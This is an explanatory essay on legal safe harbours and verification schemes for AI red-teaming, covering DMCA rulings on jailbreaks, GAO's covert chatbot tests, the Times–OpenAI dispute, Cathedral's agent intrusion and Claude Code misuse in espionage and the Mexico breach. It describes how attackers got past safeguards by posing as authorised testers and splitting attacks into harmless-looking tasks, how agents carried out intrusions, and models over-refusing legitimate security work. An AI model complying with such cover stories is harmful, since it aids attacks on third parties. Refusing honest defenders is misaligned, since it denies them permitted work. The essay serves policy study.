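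In 2022 the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Act. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using what one learns mainly to improve security or safety. This was a gain for security researchers, but the policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so it does not change the statute or stop a company from suing. It also covers only research into security flaws, and a serious fault such as a chatbot giving worse advice to women than to men would hardly count as one. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked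 the department for guidance on AI.

The other law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Congress had in mind digital locks such as the encryption on a film. A chatbot's guardrails also keep users from something the company wants to withhold, so researchers feared that a jailbreak might count as bypassing such a measure. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already had one. AI researchers petitioned for their own, with support from members of Congress and a letter from the Justice Department calling for specific protections.

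In 2024 they lost the petition but won much of the argument. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, refused the exemption partly because the Office thought the researchers did not need it. In its view, three common techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a system's guardrails;
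- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- getting round limits on how fast a user may send requests.

The Center's account is naturally positive about this clarification because it comes from campaigners who had asked for it. Even so, a researcher threatened with a Section 1201 claim over a jailbreak now has a good reply.

The Copyright Office said only that certain acts fall outside Section 1201, whereas an exemption would have protected a type of research. Someone who opens a new account after a ban doesn't break the copyright rules, but may still breach the company's terms and face a dispute under the anti-hacking law. The Center also thinks Section 1201 probably still forbids bypassing encryption for AI research unrelated to security. Such research includes much of the work on discrimination, false answers and offensive content. The next chance to ask for an exemption comes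 in 2027.

A company's safe harbour can fill some of these gaps, since a company can waive its right to sue and declare that it authorises the research. It cannot give immunity from prosecution. Some requests to an image or video generator are crimes in certain countries whatever their purpose, and only governments can change that. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for protection to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages bounties and legal protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

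### Would a safe harbour protect attackers?

Longpre and colleagues would base protection on what a person did, so that criminals could not gain it just by calling themselves researchers. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. The approach comes from an earlier proposal to protect people who study social media. Attackers do sometimes claim to have been doing research, but the claim would fail for a criminal who sold a chatbot's instructions for preparing a poison, because that person would have reported nothing, kept nothing confidential and tried to cause harm.

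This is a convincing defence of the legal safe harbour. Some people would abuse the protection, such as a criminal who uses a jailbreak and later reports it to look respectable. But the company gives up very little by promising not to sue. Someone willing to risk prison for poisoning somebody is unlikely to be deterred by a lawsuit over terms of service, though a doctoral student might be.

The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbour. Companies suspend accounts within hours or days, long before anyone can judge what the user meant to do with an answer. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account open, criminals would claim it too. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from criminals is the main difficulty, and offer two ways of handling it.

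One option is for a trusted body, such as a university or a non-profit, to approve researchers in advance. Each body would be responsible for the people it approved and would have its own access key, so that the company could trace any misuse to that body. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The other option is for the company to keep suspending accounts as it does now, but give researchers a transparent way to appeal, ideally to independent reviewers.

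Appeals barely help attackers, because an account stays closed until reviewers reopen it. But they are slow, and a researcher may miss a deadline while waiting. Advance approval is much more useful to researchers but carries more risk. Somebody could steal an approved key, and a company could exclude its critics by approving only a few friendly institutions. Fear of helping attackers is still a poor reason to refuse all three protections. A cautious developer could reasonably begin with the legal promise and a proper appeals process, then extend advance approval as it learns which partners to trust.

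The 90-day rule is harder to defend. It comes from software security, where a company can usually write a patch in that time and send it to all its users. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, and the same prompt may work on models from several companies when only one of them has received the report. A researcher who follows every rule and publishes after 90 days could still give attackers a working jailbreak.

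*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of engagement for the people who look for them. The group wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a legal safe harbour. They also called for shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone the flaw might affect. That infrastructure would help with a jailbreak that works on many models, though it would not settle when to publish one that nobody can fix.

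### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne offered its customers a ready-made legal safe harbour for AI research. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), a company that adopts the framework recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if third parties make claims against them. The framework covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards and tests for unintended outputs, which most older safe harbours left out.

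HackerOne's guide also sides with researchers by holding that a company should not be the sole judge of their good faith. If the two disagree, they should look to accepted standards and best practice, and the company may not withdraw protection retroactively. This is a clear improvement on "sole discretion", but it would work better if AI testing had more accepted standards. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about basic matters, such as whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts at all.

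Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes. Once a company has opted in, it can switch the protection off only through HackerOne's staff. Adopters get a badge on their programme page. Neither HackerOne's guide nor the coverage in SiliconANGLE and CyberScoop names a company that has adopted the AI version. The guide lists General Motors, John Deere, the UK Ministry of Defence and the US Postal Service as organisations with safe harbours, but does not specify whether any of them has adopted the AI version.

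Adoption also does not enlarge a programme's scope. If a bank lists its website but not its chatbot, adopting the promise does not authorise testing of the chatbot. The promise covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a shop that builds an assistant on another company's model cannot authorise attacks on the model itself. The promise does not bind prosecutors or developers that have not adopted it, and participation by the developers of the best-known models would matter most.

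CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally controlled outside research more tightly, through their own programmes. Some members of OpenAI's network of testers work as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers to do no more than they need to prove a flaw and to notify the company before publishing it. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. These rules are sensible for security testing but fit safety research less well, because one bad answer may mean little and a tester may need hundreds to show that a model treats some users unfairly.

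### Ten state bills without a safe harbour

Several American states were writing AI laws in 2025 and 2026, and legislators could have included the protection in them. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Their requirements for large developers include publishing safety plans, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. The four laws neither create an offence for researchers nor contain a safe harbour for them.

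Disclose.io's analysis concerns people who use an AI model to test *other* systems, a different group from the one Longpre and colleagues had in mind. One example is a security consultant who asks a chatbot to sort the results of an authorised scan. Disclose.io worries that a legal duty to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks gives a developer another reason to refuse the consultant, while most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the client had agreed to the scan.

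Disclose.io calls this an inference. The laws concern disasters, with thresholds of more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, and developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. It is therefore hard to know how many refusals the laws will add. The drafting could still be better, as Connecticut showed by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", which excludes a test done with the owner's consent. Under that definition, the consultant's work is not among the risks the developer must plan for, but the developer is not forbidden to treat it as misuse.

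The bills change little for people who test the models themselves. A developer must tell the state how it controls the worst risks, but an outsider who wants to check still depends on that developer's terms of service.

### The government's covert tests

One outside body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), did check whether chatbots would help to plan terrorist attacks, a subject that a private researcher would have had good reason to worry about testing. GAO carries out investigations for Congress, and Senator Maggie Hassan requested this one. The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026). GAO's study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was the source of news reports in November 2026 that Claude, ChatGPT and other chatbots had helped to plan such attacks.

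ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that in April 2026 investigators randomly assigned Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini each to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran the test once on each chatbot. In every case the safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past them with common techniques and had a plan from each chatbot in under 12 hours. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

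The four successful attempts, one on each product, show that people using well-known methods could get past the safeguards on all four, but not how often the safeguards fail or which product is safest. GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, so the study does not show that ChatGPT, for instance, planned a bombing. The information was not new, but GAO was concerned that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary describes no comparison group working without AI, so GAO looks to have estimated the time saved rather than measured it.

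A university researcher who sent the same prompts as GAO would have broken the terms of service and might have permanently lost the account. In a 2025 brief, Stanford HAI complained that companies' policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak chatbots to assess national security threats, which GAO later did. A senator had requested GAO's work, but that request did not amount to permission from the companies.

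GAO did fairly well by the standards that Longpre and colleagues set for private researchers. It tested for a public purpose and removed dangerous details from its report. It was less forthcoming with the developers. ABC News says that GAO shared its findings with them on request, whereas the proposed safe harbour would require a researcher to report a flaw promptly without being asked. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

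## Disputed tests: The New York Times with ChatGPT, and Cathedral with Anthropic

GAO tested the chatbots for Congress and had no lawsuit or business of its own to advance. Companies are quicker to suspect a tester that has one. In February 2024 OpenAI accused The New York Times, which was suing it, of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT. In October 2026 Anthropic accused Cathedral, a security startup that had got into Anthropic's business systems, of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Both the newspaper and the startup said their work was legitimate.

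### How the Times got its articles out of ChatGPT

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. A language model can memorise passages from its training texts and repeat them, although it does not store the texts as files. In Exhibit J of its complaint, the newspaper gave examples of GPT-4 producing near copies of Times articles.

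OpenAI moved to dismiss parts of the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the motion's opening, where OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". They said it had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" to get these "highly anomalous results", using deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use and exploited a bug, which OpenAI had committed to addressing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reports that the motion also referred to the "contrived attacks of its hired gun" and attributed the near copies to unintended "regurgitation" of training data and to hallucination, in which a model makes things up.

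OpenAI did not name the "hired gun" or accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) points out. OpenAI used the word "hack" to cast doubt on the newspaper's evidence, and the court had no separate offence to rule on.

The Times replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying, which OpenAI "bizarrely mischaracterizes as 'hacking'". According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the newspaper's lawyers argued in a brief the following month that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to make ChatGPT reproduce the memorised text, and that OpenAI was treating the detection of its own "theft" as wrongdoing.

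Both accounts could be true. The newspaper's tester may have typed only the opening of each article, but done so for thousands of articles or repeated an opening until the model continued it correctly. Neither "tens of thousands of attempts" nor "the first few words" gives the success rate needed to judge how readily GPT-4 reproduced an article.

The Times had a good reason to test before it sued. A copyright owner cannot look inside a model, and a court is unlikely to let a case proceed on suspicion alone. If a company's terms of use could rule out such tests, the company would control who could gather evidence against it. But OpenAI had a fair complaint that the examples could mislead. A judge who saw only the successful attempts could conclude that any customer could read the Times for free through ChatGPT, even though customers are unlikely to make tens of thousands of attempts to avoid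 paying for a subscription.

### Where the lawsuit stands

OpenAI's lawyer Joseph Gratz repeated the argument at a hearing in January 2025. OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025) reports that he told the judge the examples could have appeared only after thousands or tens of thousands of queries, and that he in essence accused the publishers of priming the chatbot to produce their text. Later that year, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some lesser claims but let the main copyright claims go ahead.

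The Times's lawsuit now runs alongside those of other news publishers, including the Daily News, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. In October 2026 the two sides argued over summary judgment, in which a judge decides a question without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes the publishers' 76-page brief. In it, they argue that fair use, the copyright rule that permits some unlicensed copying, covers neither training on their articles nor retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model while it answers. They also deny giving OpenAI an implied licence.

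OpenAI argues that training on the articles was "transformative", meaning it used them for a new purpose. It also has new evidence about copying. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

That figure comes from one side's expert and depends on what counts as verbatim. Even if it is right, it measures how often copied text appeared across a large number of conversations, whereas Exhibit J was meant to show that GPT-4 could produce Times articles at all. A flaw that ordinary users almost never encounter may still be easy to find for someone looking for it, so a collection of successful prompts is poor evidence of how much copied text ordinary users receive. The court may need both kinds of evidence, because copying inside the model and copying in its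 answers can harm a publisher in different ways.

The US government agrees with OpenAI that developers should not face broad liability for training on copyrighted texts (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). As of 2 November 2026, the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The judge could decide whether training is fair use without deciding whether the Times tested ChatGPT properly.

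### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

Cathedral sells AI-driven cybersecurity with a focus on military uses. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting body, founded it in 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it.

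The intrusion became public on 26 October 2026, when the Washington Post described a draft of Cathedral's report. Yildirim (2026) relays the main points in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*. Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into the company's internal systems through flaws in other firms' business software. In less than 12 hours, the agents had found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

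Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had gained access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. The company said Cathedral had not reached conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that someone would need to copy a model). It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, it had cut off access the same day, and it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws.

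Cathedral may have spent more than 12 hours on the test. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12-hour figure understates how hard the company was to break into, though a real attacker could also have switched to a supplier's software. The failed attempts suggest that Anthropic's own software was well defended, but the weakness in its suppliers' software is still as serious as Cathedral described.

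Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the bug bounty's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its testing, and had overstated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the "absolute minimum", in line with best practice in security research. In its draft report, Cathedral called the weaknesses in ordinary business software "a wake-up call for every company in America".

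A thief could not have used these records to copy Claude, but the salaries, job offers and internal messages in them would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach at Anthropic and what to say to them. Anthropic's list of what Cathedral did not reach is therefore much less reassuring about the staff than about the models. Cathedral had a commercial interest in making the intrusion sound alarming, but an unnamed official in the Trump administration also worried that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do it, Chinese hackers might not be far behind.

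### What the bounty allowed

Anthropic runs its bug bounty through the platform HackerOne and has merged an earlier disclosure programme into it. Under Anthropic's rules of 7 May 2026, the bounty covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks or harmful answers, which researchers send to a separate address. If the Times had tested Claude the way it tested ChatGPT, the bounty would not have covered that testing.

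Researchers who take part agree, among other things, to:

- exploit a flaw no further than is "minimally required" to prove that it exists;
- avoid opening messages or data except by accident, keep no copies, and report any accidental access;
- leave other people's accounts alone and not trick staff into helping;
- tell nobody else about a flaw until Anthropic has confirmed in writing that they may.

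In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. But Anthropic alone still decides whether they acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues objected to in 2024.

The rules require researchers to give enough detail to reproduce each flaw and to report any data they opened by accident, but not to list every test they ran. Anthropic's complaint about undisclosed testing is therefore strong if Cathedral left out systems it had entered or records it had seen, but weak if it left out only failed attempts. The published accounts do not show which it left out.

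Cathedral's claim to have taken the minimum is also hard to check. A tester might need one record to prove that a flaw gives access to a payroll system, or none if they can show the access another way. Yildirim writes that the agents found "paths" to sensitive information, while Chowdhary writes that they "reached" it, and the rules treat finding a path very differently from reaching the information. The different kinds of information could also have been exposed by separate flaws, each needing its own proof.

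AI agents make this rule harder to keep. Anthropic does not ban them, but it forbids tools that generate heavy traffic and may close AI-written reports of false or merely theoretical flaws. An agent told to find sensitive information may open hundreds of files before its operator looks at the first. The operator did not choose each file, but would struggle to call the access inadvertent after giving the agent that task.

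Cathedral may also have broken the rule on publication. A draft of its report reached the Washington Post, and an administration official discussed the report's implications. If Cathedral shared the findings before Anthropic had agreed in writing, it broke the rule. But Anthropic reportedly complained about undisclosed testing and exaggerated risk, so it may have agreed to the timing.

### Permission to attack a supplier's software

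Chowdhary reports that Cathedral carried out the test under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme. That programme may not have covered the route the agents took. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes any system that a third party owns, operates or controls, "including any service provider or contractor", even when it sits under an Anthropic web address. Under the policy, researchers should follow the third party's disclosure rules for such systems.

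The bounty rules of May 2026 do not repeat this exclusion, but they describe the permitted work as testing "Anthropic's systems". Under the same rules, Anthropic can choose to pay $100 for a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination. Anthropic evidently expected some reports about its suppliers' software, but being willing to receive a report about a flaw is different from permitting someone to exploit it.

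Whether Anthropic could authorise the test depends largely on who ran the software. If Anthropic had installed a supplier's program on computers it controlled, it could probably authorise a test of its own copy. If the supplier ran the program on its own servers, perhaps for many customers at once, Anthropic could not give permission on the supplier's behalf. Neither the suppliers nor the flaws have been made public, so outsiders cannot tell which was the case.

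The Coalfire testers had a similar problem in Iowa, where state court officials approved a break-in at a building that the county owned. The code-hosting service GitHub deals with this problem more openly, warning researchers in its bounty terms that it "cannot authorize out-of-scope testing in the name of third parties". It also promises not to share even anonymous details from a report until the affected company has agreed in writing not to take legal action or involve the police. Anthropic promises to keep a researcher's name private, but its rules let it share the details of a flaw with other companies without first getting that commitment.

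### Which facts support the word "attack"

| | The New York Times and ChatGPT | Cathedral and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-4's answers | Sales, human resources and IT systems |
| Permission | A customer's access, under terms that OpenAI says the Times broke | A bug bounty that may not have covered the suppliers' software |
| Information exposed | The newspaper's own articles | Records about staff, customers and partners, and internal messages |
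| Use of the results | Evidence in a lawsuit | A report to Anthropic, and a draft that reached the press |

The way the prompts worked is the best support for OpenAI's choice of word. If they were deceptive and exploited a bug, the Times's tester was doing much the same thing as a jailbreak writer, and AI researchers would call the prompts attacks even if OpenAI had commissioned them. The number of attempts is weaker support, because Gray Swan's contestants made far more at the organisers' invitation. The Times's payment to the tester also matters little, since OpenAI's own paper on outside testers recommends paying them fairly.

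"Hack" also suggests a break-in, but OpenAI's allegations describe something closer to a customer repeatedly prompting a product until it malfunctioned. The text ChatGPT produced belonged to the newspaper. The Times was not doing safety work either, because it tested ChatGPT to win a lawsuit and put its findings in a court complaint. But copyright owners who aren't safety researchers can still have a legitimate reason to test a product.

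Cathedral's agents exploited flaws, as an intruder would, to get into systems that held other people's information. Few of those people can have agreed to give a startup access to their pay details or messages. This counts as a test only if Cathedral had permission, so the limits of the bounty matter far more to Cathedral than OpenAI's terms of use do to the Times. Cathedral can fairly say that it reported what it found and that Anthropic invites outsiders to look for such flaws.

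If Cathedral exaggerated the danger afterwards, it would be a less reliable source, but that would not affect whether the entry was authorised. Leaving parts of the intrusion out of its report would be much more serious, because Anthropic would not know which flaws to fix or whom to warn. If Anthropic's staff later found traces of the agents in another system, they could not tell whether the traces came from the test or a real attack.

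## Attackers who claimed to be authorised testers

Anthropic could argue with Cathedral about the limits of its permission because it knew who Cathedral was. During a conversation, a chatbot has only the user's word, and anyone can claim to be a security professional with a client's approval. Attackers made such claims in two hacking campaigns that became public in November 2025 and February 2026.

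### Spies posing as a security firm

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group broke into a few of them.

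Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round the training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude it was helping with defensive testing. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, none of which looked harmful alone. Most of their tools were open-source programs that penetration testers also use, so the tools did not distinguish them from legitimate testers.

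Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, though the figure is rough because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. People chose the targets and then stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, according to a shorter Anthropic account. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

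People approved each move to a more intrusive stage, as they would in a supervised test, but they had no authority over any of the systems, and Claude had no reliable way to find that out. Claude had nobody to call, unlike the police in Iowa, who telephoned an official who had signed the Coalfire testers' letter.

According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could have matched. Over the following ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group's conduct inside the networks also contradicted its claim to be authorised testers, though such strong evidence appears only after the damage has begun. A hired tester stops once a flaw is clear, whereas this group had Claude sort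 stolen data by its value to an intelligence service and create a hidden account for getting back in.

Anthropic did not name the targets or publish its evidence for blaming China, so outsiders cannot verify much of the account. The company had little obvious reason to invent a story in which its own safeguards failed, though the story also makes Claude look capable.

### A false bug bounty in Mexico

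The second campaign hit Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, published its first findings in late February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the stolen data included a large quantity of tax and voter information. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that this time the attackers posed as bug bounty testers and presented their actions as authorised.

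Claude "initially warned the unknown user of malicious intent" but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

Gambit followed up with a technical report on 10 April. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the report found that 1,088 prompts produced 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, and that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. Early coverage counted ten agencies and a financial institution as victims, while the later count was nine agencies. Hackread describes a lone hacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* describes a small group. It also relays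 a total of 195 million stolen identities, which is more than the population of Mexico and so presumably includes duplicates or people who have died.

A bug bounty is a convenient cover story for an attacker. A hired tester should have a contract, but strangers can join an open bounty without asking first, so a lack of paperwork is not suspicious. It is easier to check the claim against the published rules and list of systems in scope that a real bounty has. No sensible organiser would let a tester copy a country's tax records, so the attacker's requests were enough to show that the work had gone far beyond what a bounty would allow. Claude's early warnings were correct, but they were of little use once the attacker could persuade it to comply.

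### When the tester is telling the truth

A developer could react by training models to treat every claim of authorisation as a warning sign. Some older models seem to have behaved this way. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When a prompt mentioned authorisation and also contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate was 50%.

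Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they expected a refusal, which would make the claim seem to cause more refusals than it did. The researchers therefore rewrote refused prompts to leave the claim out, and the refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their view that the claim itself caused some of the refusals, although a few of the prompts might have been answered on a second try without any changes. One of their explanations is that attackers so often pretend to be authorised that models learned to associate the words with jailbreaks. If so, the models had learned a real pattern, but it made them refuse honest testers more often.

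Complaints continued with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) collected several in a Russian article, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (roughly, "Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain"). Security professionals said that ChatGPT and Claude might refuse to analyse a flaw even when the product's owner had approved the work. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, pointed out that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Others complained that the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after the AI company had verified them. Some researchers were untroubled because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and looked for flaws themselves.

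Refusals do the most harm during an attack. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in that July, its staff needed to submit real attack commands for analysis. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that guardrails blocked the commands. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that each refusal forces an analyst to go back to working by hand, while the attacker loses no time.

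### How Scale graded requests and answers

In September 2026 Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers and other clients, measured how often models gave harmful help. It gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another AI model counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst model, which was open-weight, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model, meaning one that users can reach only through its developer's service or a partner's, stayed under 16%, and the best two models stayed under 1%.

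Scale's wider method for grading conversations scores the request and the answer separately. Graders first decide what the user was asking for from the prompt alone, because a harmless answer would make the prompt look innocent and a dangerous one would make it look malicious. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while a user who gets working code only has to find a target. The two scores together determine how serious the failure is.

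Oathout and colleagues score a conversation as a whole, because three partial answers can add up to a working tool. They give no credit for a cover story such as "I am a penetration tester". But they rate the same working scanner as a medium problem if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. An attacker who leaves out the victim's name, or falsely claims to own the code, could get the milder rating.

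The 1,849 prompts were also single messages, so the results don't measure how well the models would resist an attack spread over many small jobs, as in the espionage campaign. A low violation rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since a model that refused every question about security would have a violation rate of zero. For this reason Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and writes each topic in four ways to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

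### Checking the person instead of the prompt

OpenAI and Anthropic now refuse fewer requests from security professionals who verify their identity. When OpenAI extended its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, SecurityBrief US reported the company's view that access should depend on who is using a system, how they use it and what signals of trust are available. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a similar rationale for tighter controls on more capable models, proposing identity checks and records of use so that an identifiable person is accountable and somebody can intervene.

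OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 2026. The table shows the terms as of the start of December.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response | Blue, for individuals and organisations | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations |
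| Offensive testing, such as authorised break-ins and writing exploits | Red, for organisations; its most restricted model needs separate approval | Red Team Access, for organisations, with up to 75 users |
| Offensive testing of critical infrastructure | No separate tier | Specialized Access, for organisations, with up to 25 users and a review involving the US government |
| Checks on individuals | Identity check, paid plan and a physical security key | Government photo ID, paid plan and possibly a live selfie |
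| Storage of users' data | Approval does not exempt users from it | Required, except for some organisations with an existing exemption |

Anthropic gives a lone researcher more access than OpenAI does, because it includes its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in every tier and adjusts the safeguards for each one. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but requires Red approval for the newer GPT-6.2 models.

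For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Testing firms can instead show an industry accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. Applicants must also attest to security measures, such as background checks and devices controlled by the organisation, which make it harder for an outsider to use a verified account.

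Approval does not remove every limit. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with "stated malicious intent" in all tiers. Stated intent still counts when it is malicious, because admitting malice does not help anyone gain access. OpenAI bans activity "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

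Anthropic says it stores data to monitor for misuse, and by default the programme includes human review of automated warnings. OpenAI's help pages contain less about monitoring. The English terms attached to OpenAI's *Be om Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Norwegian application page from August 2026, make business customers responsible for everything done with their approved credentials. Customers must report suspected misuse immediately and pay OpenAI's costs if their breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim.

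These checks establish who a tester is, but not whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. A verified consultant could still attack the wrong server or a former employer. A state could register a real company, and OpenAI admits on the Norwegian page that it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse. Even so, the spies who deceived Claude would have had to maintain a false identity through an application, rather than just type a claim.

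### The cost to small and foreign researchers

Verification gives OpenAI and Anthropic considerable power over which professionals can use the best tools. OpenAI may suspend a business customer "in its sole discretion", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for withdrawing access when it sees a breach of its policies. Campaigners for a safe harbour objected to such wording when it let companies judge a researcher's good faith. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application.

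OpenAI can answer that it bases decisions on identity and evidence of trust, but it also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which identity documents cannot prove. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*, the company gave one of its cyber models to the American and British government testing institutes. The institutes can therefore check the model and its safeguards, but not which applicants OpenAI rejects.

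People who work alone have the clearest reason to object, because neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tiers. Anthropic admits small testing firms without an established credential only if they have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers, so even a gifted freelancer cannot qualify. The companies can fairly reply that an organisation has more to lose and can supervise its staff. Individuals can still use Anthropic's defensive tier to confirm flaws and take part in bug bounties.

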